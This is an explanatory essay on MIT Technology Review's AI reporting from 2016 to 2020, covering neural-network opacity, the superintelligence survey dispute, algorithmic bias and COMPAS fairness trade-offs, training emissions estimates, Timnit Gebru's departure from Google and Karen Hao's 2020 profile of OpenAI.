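# MIT Technology Review's AI coverage, 2016 to 2020, and Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI

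## The magazine's AI reporting under Will Knight, 2016 to 2018

*MIT Technology Review* is a magazine about new technology and its effects on society. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns it, and its readers range from engineers and executives to people with no technical training. Two reporters wrote much of its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2020. Will Knight, its senior editor for AI, covered the subject first. Karen Hao joined him in 2018, and in February 2020 she published a long, critical profile of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. The magazine also published outside researchers, who sometimes argued with one another in its pages.

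Most of the coverage concerned deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A neural network is a web of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, and still is, hypothetical. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described it as the attempt to build autonomous agents "that operate much like beings in the world". A program could do a great deal of office work and still not meet Brooks's description, so people who disagree about how close AGI is may be using different definitions.

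### Networks that give no reasons

Knight's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017) opens with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey, in 2016. The car had learned to drive from the example of a human driver, without instructions from an engineer. A large neural network took in data from its sensors and sent commands to the steering wheel, the brakes and other systems. The car drove much like an ordinary human driver, but if it hit a tree or sat still at a green light, even its designers might struggle to find out why.

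His second case came from medicine. A research group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a network called Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 people, using hundreds of variables from sources such as test results and doctor visits. It predicted a wide range of diseases, including liver cancer, from new records. Joel Dudley, who led the team, told Knight that other methods were "pretty good" and this one was "just way better". It also seemed to anticipate schizophrenia, which physicians find very hard to predict, but Dudley did not know how. The network might have found an early sign of the illness or only traces of an earlier doctor's suspicion, such as an unusual test order, and a physician could not tell which from its accuracy alone.

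The opacity comes from the way a network learns. In September 2017 the magazine ran *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?*, in which James Somers, a writer and programmer, gave an example. The network in his example classifies black-and-white pictures, each 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, by whether they show a hot dog. The bottom layer has 10,000 units, each set to the brightness of one pixel. Every unit passes its number upward through connections, and each connection has a weight that determines how much gets through. The top layer has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

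The training method, backpropagation, measures how far the outputs of the top two units were from the right answer. It then works back through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If E is the error and w is a weight, the new weight is w − η(∂E/∂w), where η is a small step size. After training on millions of labelled pictures, the network does the job well.

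The network has learned a list of numbers, though, called weights. If the second layer has a few thousand units, the first set of connections alone has tens of millions of weights, and no single weight amounts to a rule such as "look for a bun". Some units do come to respond to recognisable things, such as an edge, a corner or an open bun, but the decision is spread across all the units. AI programs built on explicit rules and logic, the rival approach since the field's beginnings, did not have this difficulty, because anyone could read the code.

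Researchers had partial remedies. Futurism's *We Still Know Very Little About How AI Thinks* described several:

- Regina Barzilay of MIT had developed a method by which a text-reading system highlights the passages it relied on.
- Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington had a similar system that attached a short explanation to the data it picked out.
- Jason Yosinski of Uber probed single units to find which image excited each one most.
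- Deep Dream, an image program, altered pictures to bring out whatever a network recognised, and when someone set it to find dogs in Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* it produced mainly dogs' heads.

In Scientific American, David Gunning of the US defence research agency DARPA described another approach, which treats the network as a sealed box, feeds it pieces of a picture one at a time, and infers its behaviour from the outputs. All of these approaches give clues to what a network responds to, but they do not show how it combines those things into a decision, and Guestrin conceded that "we're a long way from having truly interpretable AI". MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (January 2020) reported that making networks more transparent can also lead people to trust them too much.

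The blogger kripken (2026) writes that people currently understand a network's high-level goals and the low-level arithmetic of its units, but not the algorithms in between. Enough units can in principle carry out any algorithm, and scientists are still working out which ones networks use.

Knight wrote that deep learning would not transform whole industries, "or shouldn't", until its makers found ways to make it more understandable. Companies went on to deploy far larger networks without waiting for an explanation of them, so his forecast was wrong, but his view that people shouldn't accept the technology until it is more understandable is still persuasive.

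### The quarrel over superintelligence

On 20 September 2016, seven months before Knight's article, the magazine published a piece on a more distant worry, superintelligent AI. In it, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, criticized the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned that machines far cleverer than people could be catastrophic. Etzioni based his case on a poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it has recognized for long and significant contributions to the field. It asked them when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which it defined, quoting Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

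Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never. Etzioni concluded that few of the people who should know regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main complaint was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, while Bostrom had. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers and, according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". They added that the two surveys did not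 conflict on timing, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 per cent.

Expecting superintelligence in more than 25 years does not by itself show a lack of concern. Etzioni's inference needed the extra premise that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell was concerned, and he had ticked "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom thought that the experts' typical dates gave too little weight to late arrival. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that its contributors expected later timelines than most AI scientists did. It still urged starting safety research at once, because they expected that research to take several decades. Dafoe and Russell made the comparison with climate change, where people don't treat a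 delay of decades as a reason to ignore the harm.

The survey's design weakens the inference further. Its third answer grouped a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 with one who expected it in 2500, though the two might well feel differently about the matter. The results do support the narrower claim that very few of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence was close. That may have been enough to support Etzioni's complaint about alarmist headlines. He did, however, tell Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more.

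In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not defend inferring the fellows' level of concern from the dates they gave. "Time will tell," he wrote. The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition, so the fellows' unanimous answer about that decade was correct. But AI systems have since settled open problems in mathematics, and the forecast of more than 25 years looks much less safe than it did in 2016.

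### The sceptics of autumn 2017

Somers argued that deep learning comes down to backpropagation, which was an old technique. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks with only two layers could do very little, and nobody then knew how to train deeper ones. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how in 1986. Computers took another 26 years to become fast enough, and in 2012 Hinton and two students beat the best existing systems at image recognition. Somers concluded that the boom might be the delayed result of a single idea rather than the start of a revolution, and that progress might level off if researchers had already got nearly everything they could from that idea.

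Somers gave examples of how shallow these systems' understanding was. A program that correctly captioned a picture of a pile of doughnuts captioned one of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat." Changing one pixel could defeat an image classifier. A system might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old needs to see only one. Somers looked for the next advance in projects that did not yet work, such as a program by Eyal Dechter at MIT that built up reusable pieces of knowledge as a child does, and Hinton's "capsules", which arranged units in columns like those of the brain.

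The plateau did not come. Somers's premise has held up well, since today's leading models still learn by backpropagation, but it did not follow that this one old trick was nearly exhausted. With more computing power, more data and better network designs, the same method has produced systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, while interest in capsules has faded. The captioning blunder no longer represents how well machines can interpret pictures. His point about how much data these systems need has held up better, since a language model is still trained on vastly more text than any child hears.

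Brooks's essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, appeared on 6 October 2017, a week after Somers's. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and its successor for a decade and helped to found iRobot, the maker of robot vacuum cleaners (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He accepted that AGI was possible in principle but argued that people forecast it badly. They overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They credit future machines with such unlimited powers that no argument could refute their claims, and they imagine superintelligence arriving, as in a Hollywood film, in a world that has otherwise stayed the same.

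Brooks also described two errors people make in interpreting AI results. When a person labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", he wrote, we rightly assume that the same person knows the shape of a Frisbee and whether one can eat it. It is a mistake to assume the same of the image-labelling systems of 2017, which lacked this knowledge. Words like "learn" and "understand" make the mistake worse, because each covers many human abilities and a machine may have only a small part of one. He also warned against extrapolation, using the example of the $400 iPod, whose storage doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of that year held 256. He considered deep learning an isolated event and saw no law that determined when the next one would come.

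Much of this is now out of date. Current models answer the Frisbee questions easily. Brooks also offered, as evidence that self-improving AI was far off, that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Models now write and repair large programs, so that evidence no longer holds. His remark about the missing law also needs correction. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow. This is a regularity, not a law of nature, but it gave companies a reason to expect that spending more would produce better models.

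The last error Brooks describes is the belief that new technology spreads quickly, and it is the one he has been closest to right about. A van in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, and thirty years later there was still no driverless service. Brooks reviewed his forecasts in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Waymo had driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, well short of the fifty he had said would not be reached before 2028. Remote staff still send instructions to cars that get stuck. Brooks also could not find a robot that reliably helps an old person out of bed.

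Driverless cars were also one of the warning signs of approaching AGI that Etzioni proposed in a later article for the magazine, according to the forum post *new article from oren etzioni*. Brooks's evidence suggests that this sign is now partly visible.

Chatbots spread far faster, and Brooks's own reasoning explains why. He had attributed slow deployment to the cost of replacing hardware, and observed that a new copy of a program costs almost nothing to deploy. His 2018 list gave 2025 as the date for deploying a conversational agent with long-term context, which was close.

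### Biased algorithms

Knight's reporting on algorithmic bias dealt with systems already in use. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, often inherited from its data. *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care* (12 July 2017) covered the launch of the AI Now Initiative, which Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google had founded to study the social effects of AI. Crawford and Whittaker pointed to flawed teacher-ranking systems and gender-biased language software, and said these were only the cases someone had investigated. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil said such systems escape scrutiny because people expect mathematics to remove human prejudice, and so hold an algorithm to a lower standard than the human process it replaces.

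That autumn Knight returned to the theme in *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger*. In it John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, said that the real safety question was what happens when people give AI systems biased data. He saw "no technological basis" for thinking that superintelligence was imminent. Knight agreed, calling bias a lot more important than killer robots, "at least for now". He also noted that Google had a commercial interest in the issue, because it was selling machine learning to businesses whose staff might not know how to look for bias.

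The article's main example was COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and that some judges used in parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had found evidence that it may be biased against minorities. COMPAS was hard to examine because Northpointe kept its workings secret, whereas even the people who built Deep Patient did not understand how it worked. A court or legislature can order a company to open its files, and Knight had written that outsiders could understand the models then used for parole, loans and hiring if they could get access to them. Disclosure helps much less with a deep network, because its files contain mostly weights. An auditor can still detect bias in the network by comparing its results for different groups of people, even without being able to explain the bias.

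Knight later left for the magazine *WIRED*, and Hao made the harms of AI systems a centre of her own reporting.

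## Karen Hao's newsletter and reporting on AI harms, 2018 to 2020

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at the first start-up to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Karen Hao*. She then became a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz, and in 2018 she joined the magazine and began writing about AI. Her staff page, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, lists her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good.

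She also wrote The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly newsletter on the latest AI news and research. The magazine advertised it as "Artificial intelligence, demystified". The Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet, nominated it in 2019 according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Karen Hao*, or in 2018 according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

Some of her early work explained basic terms. On 10 November 2018 she published a flowchart, sketched on the back of an envelope, for working out whether something uses AI. She wrote in the accompanying article that people might need one because the definition of AI keeps changing, so a program that once counted as AI may no longer count, and because Silicon Valley had, for its own convenience, exaggerated what AI could do. A museum in Vienna exhibited the flowchart that year, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Karen Hao*,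 and the magazine later turned it into an audio piece for its podcast *In Machines We Trust*.

The workplace research firm Leesman (2019) summarised the definitions for its readers. AI in the broad sense means machines that can learn, reason and act for themselves. Machine learning, the part of AI responsible for most recent advances, uses statistics to find patterns in large amounts of data and then makes predictions from them. The broad definition relies on words like "learn", which Rodney Brooks had warned a year earlier can mislead people about machines. The definition of machine learning avoids this problem, and Hao's reporting on harm mostly concerned systems that fit it.

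### How bias enters a system

Will Knight had already told readers that biased systems were common. Hao's *This is how AI bias really happens*, published on 4 February 2019, described how they come about. She wrote that bias can enter both before and after data is collected, although people usually blame the training data.

Bias can enter when a company decides what the system is for. A credit card company may want to predict "creditworthiness", but that is too vague to compute, so it has to choose a measurable goal, such as maximising its profit or the number of loans that customers repay. Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning at Cornell University, told Hao that companies make these choices for business reasons "other than fairness or discrimination". If risky, expensive loans to poor customers were the most profitable, a system set to maximise profit would recommend predatory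 lending, even though nobody at the company had intended that.

Training data can make a system biased in two ways. The data may be unrepresentative, as when developers train a face recognition system mostly on pictures of light-skinned people and it then does worse on darker faces. The data may also accurately reflect existing prejudice. Amazon, for example, trained a recruiting tool on its own past hiring decisions, which had favoured men, and the tool learned to reject women.

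Developers also choose which attributes of a person the system may consider, such as age, income or years of experience. Hao noted that they can easily measure how an attribute affects accuracy, but not how it affects bias.

Her account explains why the obvious repairs often fail. More representative data would not help the credit card company, because the problem is its goal. Deleting gender from Amazon's records might not have helped much either, because other attributes can carry some of the same information. An auditor can compare a system's errors across groups, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS risk score, but someone still has to decide which errors should be equal. Hao returned to that problem in the autumn.

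### The carbon cost of training

On 6 June 2019 Hao published an article whose headline compared the carbon emitted in training one AI model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, told her that many researchers had thought about the problem only vaguely and that the figures showed how big it was. His comments appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions* (2019).

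The figures came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. NLP is natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The three researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran several language models for up to a day each and measured how much power the computers drew. They took the full training times from the models' developers and calculated the energy in kilowatt-hours as

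E = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) / 1000

where t is the training time in hours, p_c and p_r are the watts drawn by the main processors and the memory, g is the number of graphics chips and p_g is the watts drawn by each chip. The factor 1.58 adds the cooling and other overheads of an average data centre. Each kilowatt-hour then counted as 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide, the American average.

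For the large version of the Transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017, the machine drew about 1,515 watts for 84 hours. The totals were 201 kilowatt-hours and 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. The figure behind the headline was 626,155 pounds, which assumed the same machine running for 274,120 hours. An average American car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, so the headline figure is almost exactly five times as much.

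The 274,120 hours were an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs to find a better one, not for an ordinary training run. Google's researchers had done this search once and found a design called the Evolved Transformer, which anyone could then train without repeating the search. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the ordinary large Transformer emitted about one 650th of a car's lifetime total. The misreading was easy to make because they had listed the search under the heading "Training one model".

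The estimate for the search was also far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put its emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than the original estimate of 284. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that the program tested every design at full size, but it used a smaller model, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and gave it an eighth as many examples at a time. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. At 3.2 tons, the search emitted about an eighteenth as much as a car does in its lifetime.

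A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that one ordinary training run of the Evolved Transformer emitted 2.4 kilograms, or 120,000 times less than "five cars". This comparison makes Google look somewhat better than it should, because the 2.4 kilograms figure subtracts clean electricity that the company bought on the local grid in Iowa. The 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms before the subtraction. On that basis, the headline figure was about 20,000 times too high for a single run.

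Most of the people who wrote the correction worked for Google, and they included the researchers who had carried out the search, so they had an interest in a low number. But they also knew how much power Google's chips drew and how efficient the data centre was, which Strubell did not. Outsiders can check the largest part of the correction, the factor of 18.7, because it rests on details that Google's researchers had published in 2019, though scattered over several sections of their paper. Patterson and colleagues blamed the lack of clear reporting more than they blamed Strubell, who gave them suggestions for the new paper.

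Hao's broader concern has held up much better than her headline number. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 emitted about 552 tons, by the same Google-led estimate, which is nearly ten cars' worth and involved no architecture search. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons and the research group Epoch AI estimates 154,000, or roughly 1,300 to 2,700 cars' worth. Training emissions for the largest models have risen more than a hundredfold since GPT-3, although Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted efficient methods.

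### The courtroom game

On 17 October 2019 MIT Technology Review published *Can you make AI fairer than a judge?*, an interactive story by Hao and Jonathan Stray. The player adjusts COMPAS, used here to help a judge decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. The story uses the same data as ProPublica, which cover more than 7,200 people scored by COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and record whether police later rearrested them. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 corresponds to roughly a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, 2 to roughly 20 per cent, and so on.

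The player sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes to jail. Raising the threshold frees more people who are later rearrested, while lowering it jails more people who would not have been. Hao and Stray offered as a guide the English judge William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The player then sees the defendants separated by race. COMPAS does not use race, but at its standard threshold 16 per cent of the black defendants whom police did not rearrest would have gone to jail, compared with 7 per cent of the white ones. The player can bring both rates to about 9 per cent by setting the threshold between 6 and 7 for white defendants and between 8 and 9 for black ones. But then a white defendant with a score of 7 goes to jail and a black defendant with the same score goes home, which also seems unfair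 and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

To see why, suppose that police rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 250 of the 1,000 in group B. The program flags 60 per cent of the people whom police later rearrest, and 60 per cent of its flags are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 150 |
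| All flags | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 100 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 750 |
| False alarm rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of future rearrests in each. But among people who are never rearrested, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group that police rearrest (the base rate), s the share of those people whom the program flags, and v the share of flags that are right. In a group of N people there are spN correct flags, so there are spN/v flags altogether and spN(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people whom police do not rearrest gives

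false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If s and v are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, and it is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B. The false alarm rates can then match only if the base rates match, the program makes no wrong flags, or it catches nobody.

A court could require a 13 per cent false alarm rate for both groups and still keep the flags equally reliable, but the program would then flag only 100, instead of 300, of the 500 people in group A whom police rearrest.

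In the Broward County data, police rearrested 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants. If s and v had been the same for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false alarm rate about 1.7 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was about 2.3, so the groups must also have differed in the share of rearrests the program caught, the reliability of its flags, or both.

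These base rates measure arrests, not crimes. Hao and Stray attributed part of the difference to a history of police disproportionately targeting minorities. If police watch one group more closely, they will rearrest more of its members for the same conduct. A score that predicts rearrest equally well for everyone will then exaggerate how dangerous that group is, whatever threshold is chosen.

Hao and Stray concluded that no algorithm can resolve the conflict, which is mathematically unavoidable when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Human judges face the same trade-off. But in their view the software weakened accountability, because a defendant can contest a judge's reasoning but not the secret workings of COMPAS. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, recommended the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never became law but would have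 required companies to audit their systems for bias and explain how they approached fairness. He considered it a strength that the bill did not prescribe a definition of fairness, since the right one depends on the context.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a well-known study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. The conflict was over a paper she had written with others about large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and had become central to Google's business. Two days later Hao described a draft of the paper in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Emily Bender, a co-author and linguist at the University of Washington, had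 given the magazine the draft.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues made four main arguments. The first was that large models need so much computing power that they mainly benefit wealthy organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. They relied on Strubell's study for emissions. Hao repeated the study's emissions figure of 626,155 pounds, noted that it involved an architecture search, and told readers to regard such numbers as minimums because developers train models many times over. The figure for that search was 88 times too high.

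They also argued that nobody can properly check the text these models learn from. It contains racist and sexist language, and it over-represents countries and communities that write a lot online. Movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter have tried to change how people talk, and a model trained on a large part of the internet may miss the new usage. They called any data set too large to document "inherently risky". This objection is stronger for today's models, which learn from far more text.

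The third argument was that large models drew money and talent away from systems that might really understand language, or that might do well with smaller, better-chosen data. This argument has held up poorly. Companies kept building larger models, which can now do enough that it is hard to call the effort misdirected, whether or not they understand anything.

Finally, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that fluent text can fool people. Someone could use a model to produce misinformation about an election or the covid-19 pandemic, and translation errors can cause accidental harm. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

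Google and Gebru gave different accounts of how she left. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions, and that it had been unwilling to meet them. Gebru wrote that she had asked to negotiate a last date of employment after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email account before she got back. In both accounts she raised the possibility of leaving, but they differ on whether that amounted to a resignation. Hao's headline used Gebru's version, although she wrote in the article that many details of the sequence of events were still unclear.

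Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced a message from Gebru to colleagues. She told them that writing more documents would only tire them out, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google's leaders. In its headline, Platformer attributes her departure to this email, not to the paper.

They disagreed about the paper too. Dean said that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Hao pointed out that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work, which its authors thought insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

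Dean co-authored the later correction to Strubell's estimate, which showed that he had a point about energy. But the correction appeared in April 2021, four months after Gebru had left, and depended partly on measurements that only Google had, so Gebru and her colleagues could not have cited it.

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called Gebru's dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported when it ran Hao's follow-up interview with her. Members of Congress later cited Hao's articles on the case.

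### GPT-3, AGI and long-term risk

Hao's colleague Will Douglas Heaven wrote more about what the new models could do. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous text generator, and in July 2020 he described it as "shockingly good—and completely mindless". Gebru and her co-authors worried about much the same combination of fluent writing and no understanding. In October Heaven published a long feature on AGI, asking in its headline whether it was close and whether it even made sense to try.

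In her reporting on harms, Hao wrote little about the danger that very capable AI might escape human control. None of the four pieces described here is about it, and it was not among the four risks in Gebru's paper. Hao's staff page lists 226 posts, so four are too few to establish an exact proportion, but the magazine had defined her beat as ethics and social impact. She did profile OpenAI, a company founded to build AGI, in February 2020.

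Her later interviews suggest that the emphasis matched her views. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025), she said she did not believe AI would develop its own agency, and she objected to excusing present damage by pointing to a remote chance of AGI. The Lawrentian's *Meet Karen* (2025) quotes her as saying that the threat is people using AI as cover to gather extraordinary power, not AI "going rogue".

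Reporters have good reason to prefer to cover harms that have already happened, because they can analyse court records and interview people. But that is not evidence that the other danger is small, and it is harder to dismiss than it was in 2020 now that companies sell AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

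## How the OpenAI profile was reported and what it said

MIT Technology Review published Hao's profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), on 17 February 2020, when the company was four years old. Hao argued that OpenAI had drifted from the openness it professed. Most of her AI reporting dealt with systems that companies and courts already used, while OpenAI was trying to build one that did not exist yet.

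### OpenAI before the visit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its backers, who according to Fortune included the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, announced commitments of $1 billion. The founders promised to share their research, code and patents. Musk already had doubts about the structure. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

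Much of the promised $1 billion never arrived. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI says its leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, and fell out with Musk over the terms of a for-profit company. It published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in showing that he had wanted a for-profit too, but it included emails from the time as evidence. Musk left the board in February 2018. The public explanation was a conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI.

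Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing AGI. Jack Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, attached the Charter to his testimony to Congress that month. OpenAI declared in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, and company directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders.

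OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affected society, because arguing for good policy would not be enough. But it promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions were met. According to Tech Brew, notes by Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, show that he had pushed for this clause, and it was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019.

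The Charter also weakened the founders' promise to share their work. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

OpenAI had occasion to act on that within a year, when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model was trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November, and called this a staged release.

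In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, with Altman as chief executive, that could sell shares in its future profits. The nonprofit's board kept control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Few investments return that much, so the cap would affect investors only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, as its leaders thought AGI would make it. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile in the newsletter The Batch, mentions critics who called the cap a ploy to encourage exaggerated expectations. OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

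Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and named Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* points out that the deal gave Microsoft no special claim to any breakthrough in AGI. In announcing the deal, OpenAI wrote without qualification that the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI".

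### Three days in August

Hao had already arranged her visit by then. She had emailed Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, to propose a profile, and he had referred her to the communications team, which offered her three days at the San Francisco office from 7 August 2019. When she arrived, Brockman, the chief technology officer, told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. But the company restricted where in the building she could go and let her eat lunch with employees only once. Hao tells the story in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, and the magazine published an excerpt.

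After the visit, Hao began contacting employees directly. The head of communications reminded her that every interview request had to go through the press office. Hao refused because she thought people would speak less freely, and the head of communications then told employees to report any approach from her. The company also gave her photograph to its security staff.

Hao gathered nearly three dozen interviews and some internal documents. The interviewees included past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts, but Hao did not say how many were insiders. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk or because they feared retaliation. Those are good reasons to grant anonymity, but readers cannot tell whether a given complaint came from two people or ten, or whether those people had left on bad terms.

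OpenAI's treatment of Hao is some of her better evidence of its secrecy, because she didn't need an anonymous source for it. Many companies send reporters to a press office, but OpenAI had told the public that openness was one of its reasons for existing.

### Why build AGI at all?

On the first day, Hao interviewed Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, together. She asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI rather than something else. Brockman replied that it could help solve problems too complex for people, and gave climate change and medicine as examples. He said a friend with a rare disorder had gone from specialist to specialist for an answer, and that AGI could bring all their knowledge together.

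Hao asked why that required AGI when doctors could already use AI. Sutskever answered that people were the bottleneck, because large numbers of them communicate and work slowly and have conflicting incentives. He said a network of intelligent computers could make diagnoses and share the results very quickly.

This is a reason to want fast, well-connected machines, but not necessarily AGI. A set of narrow programs, one for each branch of medicine, could also exchange results quickly. Sutskever would have needed to argue that the hard part of a case like that of Brockman's friend is finding connections between specialties that only a general reasoner can see. That is plausible for rare diseases but less so for climate change, where much of the difficulty is getting countries to pay for remedies they already have. A more intelligent adviser would not change what each country gains by leaving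 the cost to others.

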